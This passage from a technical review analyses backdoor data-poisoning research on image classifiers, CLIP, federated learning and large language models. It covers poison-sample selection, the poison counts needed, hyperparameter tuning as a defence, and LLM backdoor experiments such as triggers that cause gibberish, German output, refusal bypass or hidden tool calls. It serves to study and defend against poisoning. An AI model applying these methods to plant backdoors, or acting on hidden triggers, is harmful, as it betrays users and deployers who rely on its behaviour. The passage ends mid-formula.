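In most experiments, researchers pick the images to poison at random. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2022) showed that some poisoned images contribute much more to an attack's success than others. They trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with one poisoned image for every 20 clean ones and counted "forgetting events", in which the model classifies a poisoned image as the target class at one step but not at the next. About 66% of the poisoned images were never forgotten. Removing the least-forgotten 40% barely changed the attack success rate, while removing even a small share at random lowered it.

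Xia and colleagues then built a search that repeatedly retrains the model, keeps the images the model forgets most often and replaces the others with new random ones. The selected images reached the same ASR as random ones with 47% to 75% of the poison count. At the same poison count, they raised ASR by only two to five points, because ASR changes fairly little with poison count in the range they tested.

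In their ablation, searching for the best images to poison helped more with 500 poisoned images than with 1,750. One setting of the search replaces all the images in every round, which amounts to random selection. It reached 87.6% ASR with 500 poisoned images, 93.2% with 750 and 97.0% with 1,750. A better setting reached 92.3% with 500, nearly as good as 750 random ones, and 99.1% with 1,750. Wu and colleagues likewise found that the choice of examples matters most at low poisoning rates.

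The selected images still worked better than random ones when the victim used a different network, optimiser, batch size or learning rate, with gains of one to six points on CIFAR-10. The main drawback is computing time, since the search involves training many backdoored models. *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency* (2023) avoids this training by choosing a diverse set of images that change little when the attacker adds the trigger.

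The choice of which examples to poison matters more in clean-label attacks than in dirty-label ones. In dirty-label attacks, most of the poisoned images come from other classes, so their ordinary content already contradicts the label. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) notes that random selection has been enough for dirty-label attacks on text but leaves room for improvement in clean-label ones. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) found that poisoning the target-class images that are hardest to classify raises ASR. In the toy model, these images have a low c.

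Turner and colleagues provide evidence for this mechanism. When they only added a patch to correctly labelled images, the ASR exceeded 50% for just one of the ten classes, even with 25% of the class (1,250 images) poisoned. When they also altered the images to make them harder to classify, 75 images were enough to exceed 50% for half of the classes. Throughout training, the model's error on the altered images was low with the trigger and high without it, so it was relying on the trigger to fit them.

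A defence that does well against randomly chosen poison may therefore face a stronger attack at the same nominal rate.

### Self-supervised and image-text training

In self-supervised learning, the training data have no labels. Many methods instead take two randomly altered versions of each image, such as two crops, and train the network to represent them alike. Augmentation is part of the objective because it determines which differences the network learns to ignore.

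In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) put a patch on a small fraction of the unlabelled images. A classifier built on the resulting network then produced many false positives for the target category when the patch was present. If both crops of an image contain the patch, the network can match them by the patch alone. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022) suggests that the learned invariance, which helps against some other attacks, may explain the vulnerability.

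The same invariance can also make a trigger fail. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) found that invisible triggers that worked on supervised classifiers failed in self-supervised training. The triggers resembled the small changes made by augmentation, so the network had learned to ignore them. Results for an invisible trigger on a supervised classifier are therefore poor evidence of how well it will work on a self-supervised one.

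Carlini and Terzis poisoned 0.01% of the 3 million image-text pairs used to train a CLIP model and reached about 50% ASR when the model classified images directly from text descriptions. In some cases the backdoor worked this way but failed when they trained a new classifier on CLIP's representations, so the configuration also includes how the model is later used.

The best way to place the patch depended on the number of poisoned pairs. With 75 pairs, a patch that was always in the same corner produced a measurable backdoor, while random placement produced almost none. Above about 300 pairs, random placement worked much better, and the backdoor then worked wherever the patch appeared. Random placement is a kind of augmentation by the attacker that makes the trigger harder to learn from a few examples but more general once the model has learned it.

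The compute needed to measure ASR limits the evidence on dataset size and placement. Training one model took about 100 GPU-hours, and measuring ASR took 32 models per setting, roughly 10,000 GPU-hours in all. For the tests of dataset size and placement, Carlini and Terzis therefore trained eight models per setting and measured how much more similar the model's representations of two images become when both carry the patch. This measure tracks ASR, but it can't be compared with the ASRs reported in other papers.

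### Filtering and deduplication

Most laboratory experiments put the poison straight into the training set, but web-scale pipelines first extract, filter and deduplicate the data, which removes some of the poison. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much poison survives when it is posted as comments on web pages. Their simulation used real crawl data and the filters of an open language-model dataset.

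They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that still had them passed the filters. The product of the three is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

Rule-based, language and quality filters removed poisoned pages, while deduplication of whole documents had no effect. The filters did not specifically target poison, since pages with ordinary comments passed 7.2% of the time, which Graf and colleagues do not consider significantly different from the rate for poisoned pages. Some pipelines also use a model to rewrite the text. This removed the poison signal from the less natural strings but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims written as ordinary statements.

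Filters do better against text that looks unnatural. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a standard quality classifier rated all the computed poisons as low quality, but the attack was not designed to make them look natural. Carlini and Terzis similarly note that duplicate removal in image-text data is meant to clean up noise and was never a security measure.

Filters for poisoned data can work well on known triggers. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, then ranked 50,000 others by the classifier's error on each. Of the 50,000, 100 were poisoned and wrongly labelled. The top 300 contained about 20 poisoned images, compared with an average of fewer than one in a random 300. For image-text data, *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) scored how unusual each pair was compared with its neighbours, removed the highest-scoring pairs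 and retrained CLIP. Removing 1% stopped a patch trigger, and removing 5% stopped every kind of trigger tested. Removing 10% did not significantly reduce clean performance.

A real defender does not know the poisoning rate, so does not know how many examples to remove. *TraceGuard* (2026) ranks the examples on several features and uses the agreement between the rankings to decide which to remove and how many.

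### What a paper needs to disclose

Abad, Krček and colleagues found that about 80% of defence papers provide source code, which settles many of these details if the code matches the experiments. To make the result repeatable without it, a paper has to state:

- **The poison count, the final size of the training set and the size of the target class.** It should also say whether the poison replaced clean images, as in the experiments of Abad, Xu and colleagues, or joined them, as in those of Xia and colleagues. Truong and colleagues give their rate as a share of the target class, so the 2% at which their sine trigger was "extremely effective" is only about 0.2% of CIFAR-10.
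- **How the attacker chose the poisoned examples**, with the random seed or a list of the images.
- **Every transformation, in order, with its parameters**, and the point at which the trigger goes in. If the attacker computes the trigger, the paper needs two lists. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024) gives both. The attacker's list includes blurring, which the victim's default does not, and a separate test covers a victim who also blurs.
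- **The input size, the resizing method and the normalisation constants.**
- **Any filtering or deduplication**, with the number of poisoned examples before and after.
- **The number of epochs, the batch size and the number of runs**, and whether the reported figure is the mean or the best. Xia and colleagues plot the best of three searches against the best of 30 random selections, so a typical random selection would do worse than their baseline curve.

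## Can ordinary hyperparameter tuning make a model harder to backdoor?

Developers already search for the learning rate, batch size and other settings that give the highest accuracy. These settings also affect whether a model learns a backdoor trigger, so the search could also look for settings that make the trigger hard to learn. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) built such a search in *Mithridates*.

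They had in mind an engineer who does not know which attack to expect and is unwilling to rebuild a working pipeline to run a defence. A hyperparameter search changes the pipeline's settings but not its code. Of the eight defences they list, one makes training take 3 to 12 times as long and another requires an ensemble of 1,000 models.

### The poisoning curve and the resistance point

To draw a poisoning curve, the tester trains a new model at each of several poisoning rates and plots ASR against the rate. The curve is usually flat at first, then rises steeply and levels off. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov define the resistance point as the inflection of this curve, where the rise in ASR begins to slow. In practice they use the point where ASR is midway between its lowest and highest values, as in the toy model.

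(The formula printed in the paper halves the difference between the two ASRs but does not add the lower one back. If ASR runs from 10% to 100%, the formula gives 45% and the midpoint is 55%. On a steep curve the two correspond to nearly the same poisoning rate.)

Each attack has its own resistance point, and the engineer cannot measure all of them. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore use a stand-in that a model learns from very few examples, which they call the primitive sub-task (here, the "test task"). To create it, they overwrite 5% of each poisoned input with a fixed random pattern and change the label to one chosen class. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, one for each pixel in each colour channel, so the pattern overwrites about 154 of them, or nearly five rows of pixels in a single colour channel. In a text, they replace a run of words with meaningless tokens.

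A larger pattern would need even less poison, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov limit the pattern to 5% of the image because they consider backdoors with larger triggers "pointless". An adversarial patch, a pattern computed to fool an unpoisoned model, covers 2% to 10% of an image and achieves the same result without access to the training data. Realistic backdoors have smaller triggers, correct labels or more complicated behaviour, each of which should make them harder to learn. If so, their resistance points are no lower than the test task's.

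### The two-objective search

The procedure has four steps:

1. Search for settings that give high accuracy, without adding any poison. This took 99 models.
2. Measure the resistance point of the test task with those settings, by training 27 models at poisoning rates from 0.001% to 1%.
3. Poison the training data with the test task at twice that resistance point and search again, this time for settings that give high clean accuracy and a low ASR. This took 360 models.
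4. Measure the resistance point again with the new settings, on test images that the search did not use.

The poisoning rate in step 3 affects whether the search can find useful settings. Below the resistance point, the model would not learn the test task under any settings, so the search could not separate good settings from bad ones. Far above it, only settings that ruin performance on the ordinary task would stop the model from learning the test task.

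Step 3 produces a set of configurations, each of which no other configuration beats on both objectives. The engineer picks one. For search tools that accept only a single objective, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov combine the two:

score = a × clean accuracy − (1 − a) × ASR

An engineer who would give up 3 points of accuracy for a 100-point fall in ASR sets a = 100/(100 + 3), which is about 0.97. The engineer uses the test poison only during the hyperparameter search and trains the final model on the original data.

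The whole procedure requires training about 500 models, compared with 99 for the accuracy search alone. At 8 to 10 minutes per CIFAR-10 model, the 500 models take roughly 65 to 85 GPU-hours.

### Gains on five datasets

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used ResNet-18 for images and a pre-trained BERT for text. CelebA contains celebrity photographs, which the model classified as smiling or not smiling, and the RTE task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Each poison count below is the resistance point multiplied by the size of the training set.

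| Dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | Resistance point (% of data) | Poison count | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 92.7 → 90.5 | 0.035 → 0.120 | 21 → 72 | 3.4 times |
| CelebA | 92.8 → 91.4 | 0.031 → 0.121 | 50 → 197 | 3.9 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 → 86.5 | 0.006 → 0.032 | 3 → 16 | 5.3 times |
| ImageNet | 57.9 → 54.6 | 0.004 → 0.010 | 51 → 128 | 2.5 times |
| RTE | 70.2 → 68.9 | 0.402 → 1.566 | 10 → 39 | 3.9 times |

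Tuning raised the resistance point on every dataset, and accuracy fell by 1.3 to 3.3 points. The gain was smallest on ImageNet, where accuracy also fell the most.

After tuning, an attacker on CIFAR-10 needs 16 poisoned images instead of 3, which is a large relative increase but only 13 more images. The image counts also weaken the paper's remark that the more complex tasks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, appear easier to poison. ImageNet has the lowest resistance point as a percentage, but poisoning it takes 51 images, about as many as CelebA and 17 times the 3 needed for CIFAR-10.

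A resistance point of three images is also hard to measure precisely. One image fewer or more would make it 0.004% or 0.008%, and the gain on CIFAR-10 would be eight or four times, respectively. The paper does not report the spread over repeated audits.

The models were trained for only 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 16 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 baseline accuracy of 89.3% is about five points below what Tajalli and colleagues got from the same kind of network. The gains may differ for a victim who trains to full accuracy.

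### Gains against four realistic attacks

The search only ever used the test task. To find out whether the new settings also resist real attacks, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried four on CIFAR-10, each altered to need less poison than the published version:

- a single changed pixel in the top right corner;
- Narcissus, a clean-label attack with a faint pattern over the image, allowed to change each pixel by up to 32 of 255 steps;
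- a pattern that changes size and position from image to image, as a physical object would;
- one trigger with two outcomes, which sends images from half of the classes to class 0 and the rest to class 1.

| Attack | Resistance point (%) | Poison count | Gain | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test task | 0.006 → 0.032 | 3 → 16 | 5.3 times | 2.8 |
| Clean-label (Narcissus) | 0.018 → 0.066 | 9 → 33 | 3.7 times | 3.5 |
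| Two outcomes | 0.053 → 0.143 | 27 → 72 | 2.7 times | 3.3 |
| Single pixel | 0.194 → 0.588 | 97 → 294 | 3.0 times | 2.5 |
| Moving pattern | 0.256 → 0.776 | 128 → 388 | 3.0 times | 3.1 |

The tuned settings transferred to all four attacks, each of which needed about three times as much poison as before. All four needed more poison than the test task both before and after tuning, but the gap narrowed because tuning raised the amount required for the test task the most. Narcissus, for example, needed three times as much poison as the test task with the original settings and twice as much with the tuned ones. Some of the gain on the test task is probably specific to the one pattern the search optimised against. An engineer who reports that gain will therefore overstate the gain against other attacks.

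### Which hyperparameters matter

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov analysed the second CIFAR-10 search with functional ANOVA, which estimates how much of the variation in an outcome each setting accounts for by itself. The table ranks the settings by their importance for the test task's ASR.

| Setting | Range searched | Share for ASR | Share for clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
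| Label noise (randomly changed labels) | 0 to 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Optimiser | SGD, Adam, Adadelta | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 to 2 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Batch size | 16 to 256 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Gradient clipping (a cap on the size of each update) | 1 to 10 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Gradient noise | 0.00001 to 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Weight decay | 0.0000001 to 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Learning-rate schedule | three types | 0.01 | 0.01 |

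The choice of optimiser accounts for 36% of the variation in accuracy but only 5% of the variation in attack success rate (ASR). Settings that strongly affect accuracy have much less effect on resistance, which is why the search could increase resistance with a fairly small loss of accuracy. For the same reason, a search that optimises only accuracy has little control over resistance.

No single setting dominates resistance. The nine shares add up to 0.37, so most of the variation comes from combinations of settings, which an engineer who changes one setting at a time would miss. The shares also have no sign, so the table doesn't show whether raising or lowering the momentum would increase resistance.

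Weight decay ranks last, although it sets the threshold in the toy model and weakened backdoors in the simple classifiers of Cinà and colleagues. The ranking depends on the search space as well as the model, and the range searched for weight decay may explain its position. The search used a logarithmic scale, on which three-quarters of that range lies below the usual value of 0.0001. Training for only 10 epochs may also have limited the backdoor before weight decay could.

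Two of the nine settings, label noise and gradient noise, are common regularisers that take little compute, but many standard recipes don't include them. Part of the gain came from adding them rather than from retuning existing settings.

In a small test on FashionMNIST, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov extended the search to the model's design, varying the layers, activation function and dropout of a simple convolutional network. This raised the resistance point 6.9-fold, from 0.028% to 0.192%, and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Tuning only the training settings of a fixed network had raised the resistance point 3.4-fold and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. This is thin evidence, from one dataset and one small network, but it fits the large differences between architectures in other experiments.

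### What more resistance costs

An engineer who wants more than a fivefold gain can repeat the second search with a higher poisoning rate, but the drawbacks grow quickly. The table shows four CIFAR-10 configurations, starting with the baseline.

| Clean accuracy (%) | Resistance point, test task (%) | Resistance point, single pixel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 89.3 | 0.006 | 0.19 |
| 87.2 | 0.015 (2.5 times) | 0.58 (3.0 times) |
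| 74.5 | 0.056 (9.3 times) | 1.78 (9.4 times) |
| 46.9 | 0.624 (104 times) | 9.41 (49.5 times) |

Making the model about nine times as resistant lowers its accuracy by 14.8 points, and making it a hundred times as resistant lowers accuracy by 42.4 points. The model with a hundred times the resistance gets more than half of its ordinary predictions wrong, and it still learns the test task from 312 poisoned images. Only the first few points of accuracy are worth giving up for the added resistance.

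Average accuracy also hides losses on rare classes. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested this by cutting the number of cats in CIFAR-10 by 90%, to 500 images, and searching for resistant settings. Accuracy on cats fell. Cats made up about 1.1% of the reduced dataset, so settings that suppress a rare trigger also suppress learning of the cat class. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest collecting more balanced data or adding accuracy on rare classes as a third objective, though the added objective would presumably reduce resistance somewhat.

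### Is the test task really a lower limit?

The audit is useful against unknown attacks only if no realistic attack needs less poison than the test task. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov support this assumption with a general argument, the four attacks above and poisoning rates from 15 earlier papers, which range from 0.05% to 50%.

The list is weak evidence because it records the poisoning rates that papers reported, which may not be the lowest rates that work. For example, it lists BadNets at 10%, although Turner and colleagues made it work with 0.15%.

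The four attacks are better evidence, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did not test a dirty-label attack with a faint trigger that covers a large area, as in Blended. The 5% limit measures area, while the toy model suggests that what matters is how strongly the network responds to the change. Narcissus, the only one of the four that spreads a faint pattern over the image, came closest to the test task, even though its correct labels were a handicap. A dirty-label attack with the same pattern might come closer still or fall below it.

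The test task could also be easier for the attacker. It uses one random trigger pattern, and the images to poison are chosen at random, whereas choosing them carefully, as Xia and colleagues do, reduces how many are needed.

The claim that tuning makes a model harder to backdoor fails for some models that accept inputs of any size. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* proves that an attacker who has never seen the training data can, with high probability, backdoor such a model with a single poisoned example. In CIFAR-10, one example is 0.002% of the training data, a third of the test task's resistance point. The attacker must know the size of the training set, the learning algorithm, the strength of the regularisation and a bound on the size of the inputs. For neural networks, the attacker also needs further information about the model.

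The proof works by making the one example very large. In the linear classifier, training minimises

½ × squared size of the weights + C × total error on the examples

so a smaller C means stronger regularisation. If the poisoned example points in a direction in which the clean data do not vary at all, its size must exceed 1/√C. If it overlaps with the clean data, the required size grows roughly in proportion to the number of training examples. The bound is a worst case, and in experiments on image, text and tabular data much smaller examples reached 100% ASR.

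Photographs have a fixed brightness range, so an attacker who can submit only ordinary image files may be unable to supply an example with such extreme values. Tables with unbounded numeric columns lack this protection unless the pipeline checks for extreme values. The proof also does not consider whether anyone would notice the example. It therefore does not refute the audit for image classifiers, but it shows that a resistance point is tied to a particular kind of input. Stronger regularisation still hinders this attacker by forcing the single example to be larger, an effect that cannot be measured by counting poisoned examples.

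Another assumption is that the attacker has no control over training. This holds when a company trains on scraped data, but it fails in federated learning.

### Federated learning: the attacker trains too

In federated learning, the training data stay with many participants, called clients. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of them. Each client trains the model on its own data for a few epochs and returns the change in the weights. The server then averages these changes. Malicious clients can poison their data and can also ignore the prescribed learning rate or number of epochs.

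Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov extended their search to this setting but assumed that malicious clients only poison their data and otherwise train as instructed. On CIFAR-10 split among 100 clients, the tuned settings raised the resistance point from 4 to 9 malicious clients and lowered accuracy from 69.8% to 67.4%.

Research on attackers who also choose their own settings is recent. In 2022, Shejwalkar and colleagues examined how features of the system, such as the number of clients, affect poisoning, but they did not study backdoors or training hyperparameters. The 2025 study that found VGG17 easier to backdoor than MobileNetV2 in federated learning examined both. It surveyed 182 papers on federated attacks and defences from leading conferences between 2019 and 2024. Of these, 31 proposed new backdoor attacks, 20 of which had public code, and 15 of those 20 attacked classifiers.

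Settings varied widely across those 15 papers, although nearly all used a momentum of 0.9. Constant learning rates for honest clients ranged from 0.001 to 0.1. Honest clients usually trained for two epochs per round, while malicious clients trained for as many as 15.

The backdoor from A3FL, an attack that optimises its trigger, looked extremely durable in its published evaluation, partly because of the learning-rate schedule. The honest clients' learning rate was as high as 0.02 earlier in training, but it dropped to 0.002 when the attack began and stayed there, so honest clients changed the model very little during and after the attack.

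### Why the honest clients' settings matter

Suppose that a share α of the clients is malicious, and that honest and malicious clients use learning rates h and m. Each round of averaging then changes the weights by

−(1 − α) × h × (honest gradient) − α × m × (malicious gradient)

If the two gradients are equally large and point in opposite directions, the model moves towards the backdoor only when

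α × m > (1 − α) × h

With 10% malicious clients, m has to be more than nine times h. If the honest clients triple their learning rate, the attacker has to triple theirs to keep up, and a learning rate that is too high makes training collapse. Increasing the number of local steps has the same effect, because more epochs or smaller batches let honest clients move the model further before each averaging.

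Extra steps help the attacker in ordinary training on poisoned data, but in federated learning the honest clients' extra steps work against the backdoor because their data contain no poison.

The researchers supported the argument with a simulation of a very small network. The backdoor's error rose with the honest learning rate and levelled off as the attacker raised their own, which suggests that honest clients can limit the attack whatever the attacker does. But the simulation favours the defender because its backdoor relabelled a region of ordinary inputs, which the honest clients' data directly contradicted. A backdoor triggered by a patch that never appears in honest data would be weakened less, mostly by weight decay and general changes to the network.

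Experiments tested the argument on a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, using four recent attacks and 10 malicious clients out of 100. The attack began at round 1,000 and lasted 200 rounds. The table shows the drop, in points, in the highest ASR the attacker could reach when honest clients changed one setting.

| Change by honest clients | A3FL | Chameleon | DarkFed | FCBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, 0.05 to 0.5 | 4 | 52 | 41 | 32 |
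| Local epochs, 2 to 20 | 13 | 62 | 35 | 27 |
| Batch size, 128 to 32 | 4 | 24 | 67 | – |
| Momentum, 0.8 to 0.99 | 6 | 18 | 10 | 27 |
| Weight decay, 0.0001 to 0.001 | 2 | 5 | 14 | 10 |

(FCBA has no comparable figure for batch size, because some combinations destroyed the model altogether.)

Every change lowered the attack success rate of every attack, though most changes barely affected A3FL. Some also reduced clean accuracy. Raising the momentum to 0.99 lowered it by up to 24.8 points, and raising the learning rate to 0.5 on Tiny ImageNet lowered it by up to 20.8 points. On CIFAR-10, a learning rate of 0.2 gave about the same clean accuracy as 0.05.

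The settings had a larger effect on how long the backdoor survived after the malicious clients left. The study measures this as the 50% lifespan, the number of rounds for which the attack success rate (ASR) stays above 50%. Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.001 cut the longest lifespan by 62% to 100%, though it hardly changed the ASR during the attack.

In these experiments, honest clients' learning rate shrank by 0.1% per round, so it was at 37% of its initial value when the attack began. In repeat runs with a constant rate, honest clients took larger steps during the attack, and the ASR after the attack did not exceed 30% for any of the four attacks. Clean accuracy fell more, since training with a high constant rate is less stable.

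In regressions over all these runs, the honest learning rate and the number of local epochs had significant effects on the ASR during the attack. Batch size and weight decay significantly affected only the ASR that remained afterwards, and momentum had no significant effect on either. Each regression explained less than a fifth of the variation, so the results are useful for choosing which settings to tune but not for predicting an ASR.

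### Tuned settings and an adaptive attacker

The researchers then searched 24 combinations of honest clients' training settings for the best trade-off between clean accuracy and attack success rate. They recommend an initial learning rate of 0.15, 10 local epochs, a batch size of 32, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005.

With these settings and no defence, A3FL's 50% lifespan fell from 1,000 rounds to 14, and clean accuracy fell by 2.9 points. The researchers followed the models for only 1,000 rounds after the attack, so the original backdoor may have lasted longer.

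The comparison is with A3FL's original settings, which were unusually favourable to the attacker. In the toy model, once poisoning stops, weight decay shrinks the trigger weight by an amount proportional to the learning rate and the number of steps per round. By the time of the attack, the tuned learning rate has decayed to about 0.055, 28 times the original 0.002. Five times as many epochs and half the batch size give ten times as many steps, so the tuned clients would shrink the weight about 275 times as much per round. Compared with common settings (an initial rate of 0.1 with the same decay, two epochs and batches of 64), the factor is only 15. Much of the 98.6% therefore comes from replacing settings that favoured the attacker.

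The test included an adaptive attacker, who knows the honest settings and tunes their own in response. One version of the attacker picked the best value of each setting separately, and a stronger version searched all the settings together. It is realistic to assume the attacker knows the honest settings, because the server has to send them to every client, including the malicious ones. Giving each client random settings would hide them, but this stopped the model from learning the ordinary task in four of six tests.

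Against the stronger attacker, the tuned settings lowered the average ASR of the four attacks from 60.7% to 29.4% with no defence, but the results varied widely by attack. A3FL's ASR fell only from 95.6% to about 85%. Chameleon reached 12% and DarkFed 17%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. FCBA reached 3%, but clean accuracy during that attack was 11.6%, so the attacker had wrecked the model instead of backdooring it. The 3% still lowers the average ASR as if the defender had succeeded.

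The tuned settings made A3FL's backdoor fade quickly once the malicious clients had left, but an attacker who stays can keep it working. This matters for any service that uses the shared model while training continues.

The researchers' settings reduce communication with the server but increase computation on the clients. The researchers write that the settings add no computing overhead, because the model reached 80% accuracy in 164 rounds instead of 247. But clients train for 10 epochs per round instead of two, which comes to 1,640 passes over the local data instead of 494, or about 3.3 times as much work on each participating device.

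### What tuning can and cannot replace

In the federated tests, the right defence still helped against the A3FL attack after tuning. A3FL's ASR was about 85% with no defence, 73% with FoolsGold, which reduces the influence of clients whose changes look alike, and 57% with MultiKrum, which averages only the changes that lie closest together. Bulyan, another filter, made no improvement at 87%. This benefit was not visible in the averages because the other three attacks were already weak. With the tuned settings and the stronger attacker, the average ASR was 29.4% without a defence and 29.5% over four defences that filter or reweight the clients' changes. The researchers conclude that no defence, or only FoolsGold, may be enough, but the A3FL results do not support leaving defences out.

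Tuning also cannot replace defences when the attacker controls a large part of the data. Even the configuration that lost 42 points of accuracy had a resistance point of 0.6% for the test task, whereas some existing defences are claimed to work with up to half of the training data poisoned. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov present their method as a complement to such defences. Their search could tune the hyperparameters these defences add, but they left this to future work.

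Tuning can replace an arbitrary choice of settings. The default configuration affects security, usually in ways no one has examined, and the audit measures that effect by training a few dozen models. The measurement is most useful when combined with a limit on how much any one source can contribute. If each contributor to a dataset the size of CIFAR-10 can supply at most five images, an attacker with the test task needs one account under the original settings and four under the tuned ones. Halving the quota to two or three images would roughly double the number of accounts needed in both cases without reducing accuracy, provided that enough honest contributors remain.

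## Does attack success on large language models depend on training in the same way?

Training a large language model takes several stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. Fine-tuning then teaches it to follow instructions, and safety training teaches it to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can poison any of these stages, but a backdoor planted early has to survive the later ones.

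Earlier work on pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, which amounts to a very large number of documents for a large model. In October 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

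### The pretraining experiment

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing time efficiently, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. For the two smallest sizes, they also trained additional models on half and double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. With three random seeds per combination, this came to 72 models.

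The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

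Souly and colleagues found that about the same number of poisoned documents was needed at each model size, but they tested nothing between 100 and 250 documents, so the true threshold could differ by a factor of up to 2.5 between sizes. That is still small compared with the more than 20-fold increase in clean data. Model size and dataset size also grew together in the main comparison, and larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. Only the runs with half and double the data separate the effects of model size and dataset size, and they cover only a fourfold range of dataset size.

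This fits the toy model's result for a fixed number of epochs, since pretraining often makes a single pass through the data.

### How the poison is spread

To run tests with less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and published checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training). This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch from 10% to 50%, and inserted poisoned batches at every step, every second step or every fifth step. Overall poisoning rates ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar ASR.

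The poison count predicted attack success less well when each batch contained more poisoned examples, because the model then needed more of them in total. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data. When every example was poisoned, ASR was high after four batches, or about 4,000 examples. Poison scattered across a web-scale dataset would rarely be this dense.

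They also started from three checkpoints, taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of Pythia's 143,000 batches. At the same learning rate, the model learned the backdoor about equally fast from each one, so the amount of earlier clean training made little difference.

### Fine-tuning and the learning rate

In the fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They repeated the German backdoor attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. ASR passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

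They then searched for a formula that fits the GPT-3.5 Turbo results:

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^m)

where n is the dataset size and m the poison count. Solving it for an ASR of 80% gives 32 poisoned examples at n = 1,000 and 37 at n = 100,000. Both are below the 50 to 90 that the experiments needed, so the formula is a better guide to how weakly the count depends on dataset size than to the count itself. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data can produce a different formula.

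The learning rate mattered much more than the dataset size. On GPT-3.5 Turbo with 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% attack success rate from 90 to 20. The toy model also predicts a reduction, but a 16-fold one. Llama also needed fewer poisoned examples at higher learning rates. For image classifiers, the evidence that higher learning rates reduce the poison needed came mainly from the toy model.

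The learning rate also determines how much the position of the poison matters. At a constant rate, 100 poisoned examples at the end of Llama's fine-tuning were enough for the attack to succeed. When the rate fell steadily during training, poison at the end mostly failed because the last updates to the model were so small. The effect of poison at the beginning faded as clean training continued, and ASR was close to zero after 100,000 clean examples.

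*The 'Sure' Trap* and *SilentCall* support the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a similar constant-number pattern in fine-tuning, in both open-weight and closed models. *SilentCall* planted hidden tool calls (requests that a model sends to other software) in Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. In 161 runs, no backdoor reached 90% ASR with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. The training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) did not predict which runs near this boundary would succeed.

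### When more clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can make a backdoor work. A constant poison count suggests only that clean data do not hinder the attacker. They instructed Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers, which contained no German, for a user named Michael. A copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael. When the training data also included 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users, the copy answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

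Longer training does not explain this. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced a German rate of at most 4%. When the dataset stayed at 30,000 examples, the German rate peaked at 58.7% with 30% of the data poisoned and fell to zero when all of it was poisoned.

A toy model with two features shows how this can happen. Suppose that each poisoned example contains a task feature of size t and a trigger feature of size s, while the test prompts contain only the trigger. With very weak weight decay, training on the poison alone finds the smallest weights that fit the labels. The trigger alone then produces a share

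s² / (s² + t²)

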